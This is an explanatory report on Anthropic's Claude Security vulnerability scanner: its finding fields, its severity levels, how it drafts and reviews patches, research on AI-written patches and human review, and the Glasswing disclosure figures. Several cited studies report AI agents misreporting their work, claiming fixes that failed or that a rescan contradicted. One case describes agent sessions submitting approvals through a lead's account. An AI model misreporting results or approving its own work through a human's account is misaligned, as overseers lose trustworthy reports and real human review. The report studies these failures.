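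Other researchers run the attack where they can. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, a coding agent writes a proof of concept and runs it in a sandbox, which records whether the attack reaches the suspect code. If the agent cannot run the proof of concept, the report still lists the unresolved conditions, and its conclusion stays cautious. Galea Curmi and Wilde require a working proof of concept before they report a flaw to a project's maintainers.

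An attack may fail only because the agent configured the program wrongly, or succeed only because the test setup lacks the company's real protections. Still, running an attack provides evidence that three readings of the same source code cannot. The plugin supplies reproduction steps with each finding but leaves it to the user to try them.

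## What a vulnerability report contains

In the February preview, teams reviewed findings, inspected the suggested patches and approved fixes in the dashboard. In its announcement, Anthropic did not specify the levels of the severity and confidence ratings or list what else a finding contained.

According to Anthropic, each finding in the April beta came with Claude's level of confidence, the flaw's severity and likely impact, and instructions for reproducing it. When a writer for Classmethod tried the beta in May, the dashboard showed a summary and a list of findings, each of which could be opened to see the details. By August, each finding also had a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers types of software weakness so that different tools can refer to them in the same way.

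### The fields of a finding

The most complete list comes from Anthropic's help page for the hosted version released in October.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the finding |
| Severity | Critical, High, Medium or Low |
| Category | The type of flaw, with its CWE number if one applies |
| Location | The file and lines, with a link to the source |
| Status | Open or Resolved, and the date Claude found the flaw |
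| Assignee | The person responsible for the finding, if there is one |
| What Claude found | What the flaw is and why it matters |
| How to fix | Guidance on resolving it |
| Evidence | The files and lines Claude cites, with the branch and commit it scanned |
| How the attack works | How an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw |
| Why Claude believes it | The exploit scenario, its preconditions and its impact |
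| History | Every change to the finding, newest first |

A resolved finding also states how the team or Claude closed it, and may include a note.

The evidence can cover files in several repositories. The commit matters because later edits move lines, so the newest version of a file may have something else at the cited line. Some findings include a diagram of the attack path, the steps from an attacker's first request to the harm. Cornelißen reports that users can ask for this diagram.

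The "Why Claude believes it" field is probably the most useful one for a sceptical reader, because it lists preconditions someone can check. Claude writes this explanation itself, though, so a false finding can come with a convincing explanation.

The history may not cover everything that happens to a flaw. Anthropic now says that a returning flaw normally appears as a new finding while the old one stays marked as fixed, so a reader may have to look at both records to see that the fix failed. In October, Anthropic wrote that the fixed finding would reopen automatically.

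### Severity and confidence

Severity rates how harmful a flaw would be and confidence rates how likely it is to be real, so a finding can be high on one and low on the other.

Suppose the invented shop has a refund endpoint, and the code never checks who is making the request. If the endpoint is open to the internet, anyone could view and change payments. But many companies protect their applications with a gateway, a server that turns away visitors who haven't logged in, and they often keep its settings outside the repository. Claude cannot tell from the source code whether the shop has one. The finding therefore deserves a high severity rating and a low confidence rating. An engineer who knows the shop's setup could check in minutes, and should do so soon because the possible damage is large.

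Suppose the shop's error pages show which version of its web framework it runs. Claude can be nearly certain of this, because the code prints the version number. The harm is small because the number only helps an attacker choose what to try next, so the fix can wait.

Combining the two ratings into one score would hide this difference. If a team rated harm out of 10 and multiplied it by the probability that the flaw is real, the refund finding might score 10 × 0.2 = 2 and the version number finding might score 2 × 1 = 2, even though the team should investigate the first today and can leave the second for routine maintenance.

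ITPro's *Anthropic targets vulnerability detection gains with Claude Security public beta* describes the confidence rating as a percentage. Anthropic calls it only a "rating", and the early plugin used labels such as high and medium, based on the verifiers' votes. A percentage would be meaningful only if it matched the share of findings that were real, for example if about 80% of the findings marked 80% were real. Anthropic has not published a comparison of confidence ratings with actual results for any version.

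Anthropic says that after a user drafts a threat model, Claude can now also use the plugin to write a separate file stating whether each finding's preconditions are met, not met or not shown in the sources it read. For the refund endpoint, "not shown" would be the right entry until someone gave Claude the gateway's settings.

### The four severity levels

Anthropic defines the hosted product's levels by what an attacker needs and what a successful attack achieves.

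| Level | Criteria | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone can exploit the flaw over the network, with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions. The attacker can both read and change data. | An outsider can run code on an internet-facing service without logging in. |
| High | The impact is serious, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or the damage is partial. | A logged-in attacker can use SQL injection to read and change data. |
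| Medium | The impact is limited, and the attack has one realistic precondition, such as a login. | A logged-in attacker can use SQL injection to read a few non-sensitive fields. |
| Low | The impact is limited. The attacker needs a login or a nearby position on the network, and also special conditions outside their control. | An attacker close to the server on the network can work out a secret from response times, after thousands of requests. |

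The Critical level appears to be newer than the others. Classmethod recorded only High, Medium and Low in May, so a High rating from then could correspond to either Critical or High now.

Under these criteria, a flaw that requires a login cannot be Critical, however much damage it does. That makes sense for an internal system with 20 known users, but less sense for a shop where anyone can open an account in a minute. The criteria also do not give a severity for a flaw that shows a few harmless fields to anyone without a login. And because they measure damage by access to data, it is unclear how to rate a flaw that only crashes the site.

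Claude rates each finding by how exploitable it is in the particular codebase, not by its category. Anthropic's examples put SQL injection behind a login at both High and Medium, depending on the data an attacker could reach. The shop's missing ownership check could fall anywhere on the scale:

| Version of the missing check | Rating under the criteria |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can read and change all orders without logging in | Critical |
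| Any logged-in customer can read other customers' names and home addresses | High |
| Any logged-in customer can read only the dispatch dates and parcel counts of other orders | Medium |
| The same limited data is exposed, but order numbers are long random strings that an attacker could obtain only if a customer happened to reveal one | Low |

These ratings apply the published criteria by hand, and Claude might judge a borderline case differently.

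Anthropic directs teams to change a rating by editing the project's threat model. The help page does not describe a way to override the rating of a single finding. If Claude rates the orders flaw too low because the threat model wrongly describes the endpoint as internal, the team would correct that description. The correction could also change the ratings of other flaws in the same part of the shop.

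### A sample report for the orders flaw

This invented report uses the hosted product's fields to describe the version of the flaw that exposes customers' addresses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers can view other customers' orders |
| Severity | High |
| Category | Authentication and access: insecure direct object reference (CWE-639) |
| Location | `routes/orders.js`, lines 2–5 |
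| Status | Open; Claude found the flaw on 3 November 2026 |
| Assignee | None |
| What Claude found | The order endpoint checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the order belongs to them. Any customer can read another customer's name and home address. |
| How to fix | Return an order only if its owner's number matches the customer number in the session. Otherwise, respond as if the order did not exist. |
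| Evidence | `routes/orders.js`, lines 2–5; `middleware/auth.js`, lines 2–5; `db/orders.js`, lines 2–6. Branch `main`, commit `4e1f9a2`. |
| How the attack works | Customer 7 logs in and requests `/orders/123`, which belongs to customer 8. The server returns the whole order. By trying other numbers, customer 7 can collect more addresses. |
| Why Claude believes it | The login check looks only for a customer number in the session, and the query selects an order by its number alone. No other code in the repository compares the two customers. The attacker needs an account, which anyone can create. |
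| History | 3 November 2026: Claude opened the finding |

The finding is rated High because home addresses are sensitive, although the attacker needs a login and can only read the data. CWE-639 covers programs that let a user reach someone else's record by changing the value that identifies it.

If each order contained only the customer's number, a dispatch date and a parcel count, customer 7 could learn when customer 8's parcel left the warehouse, but not where it went. The severity would drop to Medium, and the descriptions of the impact would change to match. The location, the evidence and the fix would stay the same.

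None of the three cited files shows which rating is right. The query selects every column in the `orders` table and the route sends the whole row, so the severity depends on what the shop stores in that table. A developer who later added an address column would raise the flaw from Medium to High without editing any of the cited lines. Anthropic does not say whether Claude would then re-rate the open finding.

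### Whether hosted findings still have a confidence rating

The current hosted product probably does not show a separate confidence rating, although Anthropic promised one in February and repeated the promise in April and August. Anthropic wrote on a June product page that severity and confidence ratings together would give teams a "short, ranked list". An undated course for Anthropic's partners also lists both ratings.

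All three dated posts came before the October version. The list of fields Anthropic published that month doesn't include a confidence rating, and neither does the current list. In a late-November copy of the product page, Anthropic says findings come with "severity ratings and suggested fixes" and doesn't mention confidence. Pogorelec, describing the October update, also mentions severity but not confidence.

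Anthropic has not announced that it removed the rating, and the dashboard could show one that the documentation leaves out. More likely, the rating was part of the earlier version, which Anthropic has since retired. "Why Claude believes it" gives the reasons for a finding, but a team cannot sort 200 findings by written explanations. The plugin still gives each finding both ratings.

### Getting findings out of the dashboard

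Security teams often track vulnerabilities from several tools in one place. In April, Anthropic added exports as CSV files, which open in a spreadsheet, and as Markdown, a simple text format. It also added webhooks, which automatically send a message to another system when something happens. A webhook could post new findings in a Slack channel or create tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work.

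The October version added an API that lets a company's own programs read findings, mark them resolved or reopen them. Each program uses an access token with the same permissions as the person who created the token. Anthropic also offers a connector based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools. With the connector, an engineer can ask Claude to show a finding and later mark it resolved, without opening the dashboard.

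In its current instructions for exporting findings, Anthropic lists the API, the connector and webhooks, but not CSV or Markdown. A team that wants a spreadsheet may therefore have to build one from the API.

The move to the new version also affected existing integrations. Anthropic copied the findings from most old projects but gave them new IDs and replaced the date Claude first found each flaw with the date of the move, so a tracking program may import old flaws as new ones. Webhooks to systems other than Slack got a new signing secret, which the receiving system uses to confirm that a message is genuine. A system that checks signatures rejects the messages until someone gives it the new secret, and Claude Security drops them after a few retries. Customers can no longer open the earlier version or export anything from it.

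The plugin saves its results as files on the user's computer. In July there were three, according to Anthropic: a Markdown report for people to read, a machine-readable version of the same findings, and a revision stamp. The stamp records which commit the plugin scanned, the effort level, whether the code included uncommitted changes, and how thoroughly the agents verified the findings. Anthropic has since added a file in SARIF, a standard format for code analysis results. GitHub can read this file, so a team can see the plugin's findings alongside those from its other scanners. Customers of the hosted product can also use a plugin command to view their hosted findings in a Claude Code session.

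A report explains how to exploit unfixed vulnerabilities, so it could help an attacker who obtained it. The plugin puts a `.gitignore` file in the results folder, which tells Git to leave the folder out of commits. Some packaging and deployment tools ignore `.gitignore`, so Anthropic advises users to move the folder elsewhere before running them. The plugin can also scan pull requests through GitHub Actions and post its review there. In a public repository, that review can reveal a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it.

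## How a patch is written, tested and delivered

In the hosted product, a person has to approve every patch, but Anthropic has described the steps before that approval differently at different times.

### From finding to pull request

In the February preview, teams inspected and approved suggested patches in the dashboard, but Anthropic did not explain how an approved patch reached the repository.

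In April, Anthropic wrote that Claude generated instructions for a targeted patch, which the user opened in Claude Code on the web to work through the fix. In the Classmethod trial in May, the writer clicked "Create fix", and Claude Code changed the code and pushed the change to the repository. A "Create PR" button then opened a pull request. On its June product page, Anthropic described a branch ready for a pull request and a patch whose diff the user inspected in the dashboard.

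The October version has a "Fix" button that opens a Claude Code session for a single finding. Customers without Claude Code in the cloud copy a prompt into their own Claude Code instead, according to Anthropic.

These accounts differ mainly on when Claude writes the diff. The February and June descriptions suggest that it was already waiting in the dashboard, whereas in the April, May and October accounts Claude Code works on the fix after the user asks for it. Anthropic still says on its current product page that every finding includes a recommended patch. But in the October list of what a finding contains, the only item about the fix is a "How to fix" field with written guidance. Claude therefore most likely writes the diff in the fix session.

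Scans have used Claude Mythos since August, but Anthropic said at the time that fix sessions use the models the customer's organisation already has in Claude Code. A less capable model may therefore have to fix a flaw that Mythos found. The explanation, evidence and guidance in the finding should help, but the model still has to work out where the change belongs and what else it might affect.

Anthropic says several teams went from a scan to an applied patch in a single sitting during the preview. It did not say how many of those patches fully removed the flaw.

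### How the plugin drafts and reviews a patch

Anthropic's descriptions of the hosted fix session do not mention a separate review of the patch before the user sees it. The plugin does have one, and Anthropic documents the procedure:

1. The user picks "Suggest patches" from the plugin's menu, or types a request such as "fix finding F3", and chooses which findings to address.
2. The plugin checks that the report still applies to the code. If the commit it scanned is no longer part of the current history, the plugin offers a new scan.
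3. An agent drafts each patch in a scratch copy of the repository.
4. A separate agent reviews the patch. It runs the project's tests when it can and reads the diff for anything new the patch might introduce.
5. If the patch passes, the plugin saves it as a file, such as `F3.patch`, with a note explaining the change.
6. The user reads the note and applies the patch with the command `git apply`, or asks Claude to apply it and open a pull request.

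The reviewer must be able to vouch that the patch addresses its one finding, introduces no new vulnerability and leaves behaviour otherwise unchanged. If it can't vouch for all three, the user gets, instead of a patch, a short note explaining why. The flaw may still be real but hard to fix without side effects.

In July, the plugin applied its behaviour rule strictly, so changing which inputs the code accepted counted as a change in behaviour. The reviewer also had to reject any patch that weakened security while claiming to improve it, for example by loosening a login check or disabling a test.

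According to Nikiforov, the July plugin gave editing tools only to the agent that wrote the patch, for use inside the scratch copy. The reviewer could read files and run commands, so it could run the tests, whereas the agents that verify findings may only read code. Anthropic now warns that an agent can still edit the user's own files by mistake, despite the scratch copy, and advises running `git status`, which lists changed files, after the job.

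It is unclear how many agents review each patch. The documentation describes one, but Anthropic's plugin listing refers to an "adversarial panel."

The review is also weaker when the project has few tests. In July, Anthropic said the patch's note would indicate when the patched code had no tests. Even a large test suite may not cover the flaw. The invented shop could have a hundred tests in which customers view their own orders and none in which a customer tries to view someone else's. All hundred would pass both before the fix and after a fix that did nothing.

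### Adding the ownership check

The shop's flaw is that any logged-in customer can view any order. This illustrative patch adds the missing check to the route. Lines that start with a plus sign are new:

```diff
--- a/routes/orders.js
+++ b/routes/orders.js
@@ -1,5 +1,8 @@
 // routes/orders.js
 router.get("/orders/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
   const order = await findOrder(req.params.id);
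+  if (!order || order.customer_id !== req.session.customerId) {
+    return res.sendStatus(404);
+  }
   res.json(order);
 });
```

When customer 7 requests order 123, which belongs to customer 8, the new lines compare the two customer numbers and the server responds with 404, the standard web code for "not found". She gets the same response for an order that doesn't exist, so she can't tell which order numbers are in use.

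Even this small patch could break something that worked before. The old code returned an empty response and a success code when the requested order didn't exist, and another program might depend on that. Also, if the session stored customer numbers as text and the database returned them as numbers, `!==` would treat them as different and lock every customer out of their own orders. A test in which a customer views their own order would catch this, but a reviewer who only read the diff could easily miss it.

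Now suppose the shop has a second route, in another file, that produces invoices:

```js
// routes/invoices.js
router.get("/invoices/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const order = await findOrder(req.params.id);
  res.send(renderInvoice(order));
});
```

The patch closes `/orders/123` but leaves `/invoices/123` open, so customer 7 can still read customer 8's address. A test that repeated the reported attack would pass, because that attack no longer works.

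A developer could fix both routes by moving the check into `findOrder`, so the database returns an order only if the customer number also matches. But if support staff have a page that uses `findOrder` to look up any order, the change would break that page. For a complete fix, the developer has to find everything that calls the function and decide which callers serve customers.

The plugin requires each patch to address only the finding it was written for, so the reviewer could reasonably accept the incomplete version. The invoice route would then remain vulnerable unless the scan had reported it separately.

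Anthropic addresses this problem in a separate open-source toolkit for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *patch*, the instructions for the toolkit's patching step, tells the agent to trace the flaw to its root cause and search for the same pattern elsewhere. The agent must then look for an input that gets around its fix, and add a test that fails without the patch and passes with it. The reviewer sees the flaw's location and category and the diff, but not the author's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict. The plugin may use similar instructions, but its documentation does not mention a search for related routes or a new test.

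### What studies of AI-written patches have found

People also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) describes one in PyYAML, a widely used Python library, that left a flaw that later allowed attackers to run code. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that such fixes are hard to spot because a patch can stop the known attack and pass the project's tests while the flaw is still reachable by another path.

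*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with AI agents. The researchers gave 11 agents, including Claude Code running Opus 4.8, 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Each agent received the repository, an input that crashed the program, a crash report and the tools to build and run the code. The researchers then tested each patch with related crashing inputs, compared the patched program's behaviour on ordinary inputs with that of a version they had fixed themselves, and ran the project's tests.

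| Test of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The original input no longer crashes the program | 97.7% |
| No related input crashes it either | 75.6% |
| The program's intended behaviour is intact | 68.1% |
| No related crashes and intact behaviour | 56.8% |

In 87 tasks, Claude Code's patch stopped the original crash but failed the further tests. Of those patches, 47 only added a local check near where the program crashed, so other inputs could still trigger the flaw by a different path. If the original crash were the only test, Claude Code would seem to have fixed nearly every flaw.

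Some patches removed the flaw but broke the program. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the library then returned the wrong number of faces for a model. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Claude Code's success rate only from 56.8% to 58.2%, so more computing would not have prevented most of the failures.

These figures are relevant to Claude Security because customers have used Opus 4.8 with the plugin. But Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, which made the tasks harder than those in a random sample. The agents also started from a crash instead of a written explanation of the flaw, and no separate reviewer could withhold a bad patch. The error rate for Claude Security's patches could therefore be quite different.

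In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of flaws, including access-control flaws, in 353 synthetic projects written in six programming languages. They ran nine models, again including Opus 4.8, in two general-purpose agent programs other than Claude Code. The highest pass rate was 28.33%, achieved by GLM-5.3. This low rate is a poor guide to Claude Security's performance because the agents had to find every flaw before fixing it, whereas Claude Security tells the patching model where the flaw is.

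Of 253 unsuccessful patch attempts, 96 fixed some of the affected functions or paths but left others unprotected. Another 52 missed a rule of the application, such as who may perform an action, and 24 broke required behaviour or the connections between components. Experts also reviewed 100 patches that had passed every test and judged 8 of them incomplete.

How reliably a model patches a flaw also depends on the type of flaw. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), models were most reliable when a standard replacement existed, such as a safe way to build a database query, and least reliable when they had to add a missing check, for example on a file path or the destination of a redirect. The shop's flaw also needs a new check, and no library can supply the rule that an order belongs to one customer.

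Studies disagree on whether AI patches more often leave the flaw in place or break the program. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of patches were fully correct, and the average score was 0.832 for preserving functionality but 0.251 for security. In PatchBench, Claude Code did slightly worse on behaviour than on security. The studies used different models and tasks, but the strictness of the behaviour tests probably also matters. When Shen and colleagues stopped comparing program outputs but kept their other tests, the agents' average success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. A project's own tests can therefore miss a lot of damage.

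### Whether a second agent catches bad patches

There is good evidence that an agent should not approve its own patches. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), Claude Code had the highest success rate of the systems compared, but it reported success on every challenge, including the two it failed. One of these was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. Claude Code stopped after its first change without testing it against all the known attacks.

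*VulnBump* (2026) found a similar problem in a different task, upgrading third-party packages with known flaws. Claude Code failed 124 times when working without a scanner, and in 70 of those failures it reported fixing vulnerabilities that a rescan still found.

However, a separate reviewer may miss some new flaws in a patch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested reviewers on 265 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. Claude Code found 74.0% of the flaws with Opus 5.5 and 59.2% with Sonnet 5. Security patches are often short, which may make them easier to review than these changes.

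Attacking the patched program gives stronger evidence that a patch works than reading the diff does. *P2Patch* (2026) treated each accepted patch as a new target, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java software. Its attacking agent got past accepted patches in 41% of runs. When the system used those successful attacks to improve the patches, its scores on unseen security tests rose from 0.781 to 0.847 on one measure and from 0.421 to 0.625 on another.

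Anthropic's separate toolkit includes a step like this for findings that come with a working attack. The plugin's documentation mentions running the project's tests but not attacking the patched program, so a user who wants that check has to do it themselves. For the shop, this would mean logging in as customer 7 and trying every route that returns order data.

None of these studies tested patches from Claude Security. They show which mistakes to look for, especially a fix that covers only one path to the flaw, but not how often Claude Security makes them.

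### Tracking the fix after the merge

In the May trial, the finding's status changed to "Fixed" once the team had merged the pull request. In the October version, according to Anthropic, Claude re-checks the open findings when code in the repository changes and marks a finding as fixed when the fix lands. Since Claude checks the code itself, a fix a developer wrote by hand should count too.

The finding's record shows whether a merged pull request fixed the flaw or someone marked it as fixed. Users can also dismiss a finding as a false positive, an accepted risk or a duplicate, or for another reason. Dismissed findings do not reappear in later scans, so a real flaw dismissed by mistake could stay hidden.

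A flaw can return after a correct fix. A developer might rewrite `routes/orders.js` months later and leave out the ownership check. In October, Anthropic said that a finding marked fixed would reopen automatically if Claude found the issue again.

Claude marks a finding as "fixed" based on its own judgement of the code, and Anthropic has not published how often that judgement is right. If Claude considered only the order route, it could mark the shop's finding as fixed while the invoice route still exposed the same addresses. The status also covers only the repository, so customers remain exposed until the shop deploys the new code to its website, which may happen days after the merge.

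## What people decide and what limits their review

When Anthropic launched the preview in February, it said of patches, "Nothing is applied without human approval." According to Anthropic's June product page, Claude can write a change and put it on a separate branch before anyone has looked at it. But a person has to accept the change before it becomes part of the project.

The promise does not cover Claude's other work. Claude rejects candidate findings before anyone sees them, chooses when to scan again, and marks findings as fixed, all without asking a person.

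Anthropic requires developers to approve patches but lets customers decide how thoroughly to review them. A developer can approve a patch after testing the patched program with attacks, or without opening the diff. On its current product page, Anthropic tells customers to review every patch before applying it because Claude can make mistakes, but it does not explain what a review should include. CSIS argued that organisations have to define their own approval workflows, audit requirements and limits on automation, and avoid relying too heavily on automated findings.

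### Six decisions from scan to merge

| Decision | What a person has to judge | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| What to scan | Which repositories, branches and folders matter | A flaw in an excluded folder goes unreported. |
| What the threat model says | Who can reach the system and which risks the company accepts | Claude drops or underrates a whole group of real flaws. |
| Which findings are real | Whether the attack would work in the company's own setup | The team spends time on harmless code or leaves a real flaw open. |
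| Which findings to dismiss, and why | Whether a finding is false, a duplicate or a risk worth accepting | A real flaw stays out of later reports. |
| Whether to accept a patch | Whether it removes the flaw on every path and breaks nothing | The team believes it has fixed a flaw that attackers can still reach. |
| Whether to merge the patch | Whether it works with the rest of the project | A faulty change reaches users with the next release. |

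Early decisions can do more damage than later ones because a wrong sentence in the threat model can affect every finding in the same part of the system, while a bad patch affects one flaw. Companies usually have a formal review for merging code, but Anthropic's help page doesn't describe one for editing a threat model.

The same person may accept a patch and merge it, or different people may do each. For example, a security engineer might decide that a patch is worth proposing, and the developers who own the code might then decide whether to merge it. Anthropic advises plugin users to put each patch in its own pull request so that colleagues can review and test it separately.

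### Roles and dismissals

In the hosted product, Anthropic lets a project's members hold one of three roles:

| Role | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Full | Managing findings, settings and other people's access |
| Triage | Viewing findings, changing their status and starting fixes |
| View | Viewing only |

Administrators decide who can create projects and who can view, triage or manage every project in the organisation. The company separately controls who may merge a patch, through its settings on GitHub or another host.

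Someone with the Triage role can apparently dismiss a finding alone, since the help page doesn't mention a second approver. They give a reason and can add a note. Dismissed findings stay out of later scans, so the team doesn't have to reject the same false positive again, but a real flaw dismissed by mistake won't reappear either.

Suppose a scan of the invented shop reports the order route and the invoice route as two findings. An engineer sees that both routes call `findOrder` and lack the same ownership check, and dismisses the invoice finding as a duplicate. If the patch then adds the check only to the order route, Claude can correctly mark the order finding as fixed. The invoice finding stays dismissed, even though `/invoices/123` still shows customer 8's address to customer 7.

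A correct dismissal can also become wrong later, as the shop's threat model did after its mobile app launched. A user can reopen the finding, but someone has to remember that it exists. From a note such as "safe only while this endpoint is internal", a later reader would know when to look again, but Anthropic makes the note optional.

### How well people judge what Claude tells them

In an industry study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations from language models cut the average time a reviewer needed to check a static analysis warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. At that rate, 200 warnings would take about 10 hours to check instead of 33. Claude's findings may take longer, because a flaw such as the missing ownership check involves several files.

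But reviewers can save time and still reach the wrong verdict. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, lines of code that state what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they felt about equally confident in both cases. Explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate and more confident.

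Assertions are much simpler than vulnerability reports, so the percentages may not carry over to Claude Security. But the danger is similar, because a false finding can also come with a convincing explanation. In the sample report on the orders flaw, a reviewer would have to search the repository to test the claim that no other code compares the two customers.

Anthropic also warns that untrusted text in a repository can influence a scan.

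*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested three versions of an AI code reviewer on 34 participants. They trusted the version with detailed explanations most, but agreed most often (89.22% of the time) with one that gave feedback without the detail. The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may prompt developers to question the AI more. Because people can agree with incorrect feedback, the result does not show which version led to better decisions.

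Reviewers may also find bad patches harder to spot as models improve. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Steenhoek and colleagues observed 17 professional developers using a detector built on CodeBERT and GPT-4. Only 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems, and many of the others contained placeholder code. A patch that secures the order route but misses the invoice route is harder to recognize as incomplete than placeholder code because it looks finished.

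### Why an approval may be weak

Reviewers seem to become less critical of AI agents' code as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the researchers attribute to longer queues rather than closer reading.

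The agents' pull requests had not become smaller. Approval rates for human-written ones in the same repositories fell over the same period, so a general lowering of standards is unlikely to explain the change. Some reviewers may have learned that a particular agent was reliable, and comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Still, a team that approves Claude's patches every week should expect some of the same drift.

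*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, is more encouraging. Researchers showed developers human-written code and presented some of it as a language model's work. The developers examined that code just as closely as the rest and spent more time on it. However, a laboratory session cannot capture habits that form over months.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security pull requests had a median review time of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours for their other pull requests. The difference may come partly from more careful reading and partly from waiting for a qualified reviewer.

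Workload is a more basic limit. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue from the growing number of AI-written changes, and one participant kept hearing colleagues ask, "When do I do my own work?" The paper links this burden to shallow and missed reviews.

They also describe teams that merge code without understanding its purpose. A reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding code can check that a patch does what its note describes, but can't tell what else depends on the old behaviour. In the shop, a security engineer might approve moving the ownership check into `findOrder` without knowing that the support staff's page calls the same function.

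Tests can make up for some of this if the project has them, but a passing result can be misleading. At a fintech startup described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), an engineer reviewing an agent's pull request found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine.

An approval on record may not come from a person. The same startup required approval from an account other than the author's, but agent sessions submitted 88 of 360 such approvals through the lead's account. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that across a large set of GitHub projects, agents' pull requests often had no visible review, and agents took part in most of the reviews that did take place.

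One of Claude's patches could therefore meet a company's "one approval" rule on GitHub without anyone reading it. To rely on Anthropic's promise of human approval, the company has to make sure a person is using the approving account.

### The review bottleneck in Anthropic's open-source work

Anthropic has not published how many findings Claude Security customers review, dismiss or leave waiting. It does publish these figures for its own search for flaws in open-source software. That search is related to Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic started in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos. Reports from the search go to open-source maintainers, who are usually volunteers, rather than to companies scanning their own code.

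Anthropic (2026) keeps the totals on a public dashboard, last updated on 2 November. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
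| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. For each one, they reproduce the problem, judge whether it is a real flaw and how severe, and write a report for the maintainers if they confirm it. Anthropic calls this human work the "rate limiting step" and has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. In October, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described Anthropic as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

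Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to receive every report. This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to sort real flaws from false ones. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by 6 November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

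Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low May figure. Many reports were still within the 90 days maintainers had before Anthropic published the details. Anthropic was also probably undercounting, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and the company has to use Claude to search for those patches. Finally, the reports were adding work for already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

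The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the reports sent by May, but over two-thirds of the November total were sent later. Anthropic has not estimated how many patches it misses, so the 629 it counted is a minimum.

#### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than on 8 September. The total number of findings had grown by 11,813 over the same period. He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and questioned whether Anthropic's true-positive rate accounts for them.

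KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these numbers against the dashboard and found that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 include every reported flaw whose maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The larger number better measures how many flaws people have repaired, but most reported flaws still have no known patch. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its own product.

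Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. This definition doesn't support Garrity's view that the duplicates are a sign of other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers probably spent time on the same bug twice. Garrity's broader point, that the work of checking has shifted towards maintainers, holds up well.

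Their deadlines will also get shorter. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension if a fix is under way. The policy also commits Anthropic to agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

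Companies can usually fix their own code faster. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Security customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of the public beta. It did not say how many findings led to those patches or how long people spent reviewing them.

More findings won't necessarily help a company that is already behind on fixing vulnerabilities. Help Net Security cites a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders by Echo, a software supply chain company. In the survey, 37% said the biggest barrier to improving their software supply chain security was that they detect more vulnerabilities than they can fix. Only 11% planned to make more detection or scanning their next investment.

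## How accurate the findings are

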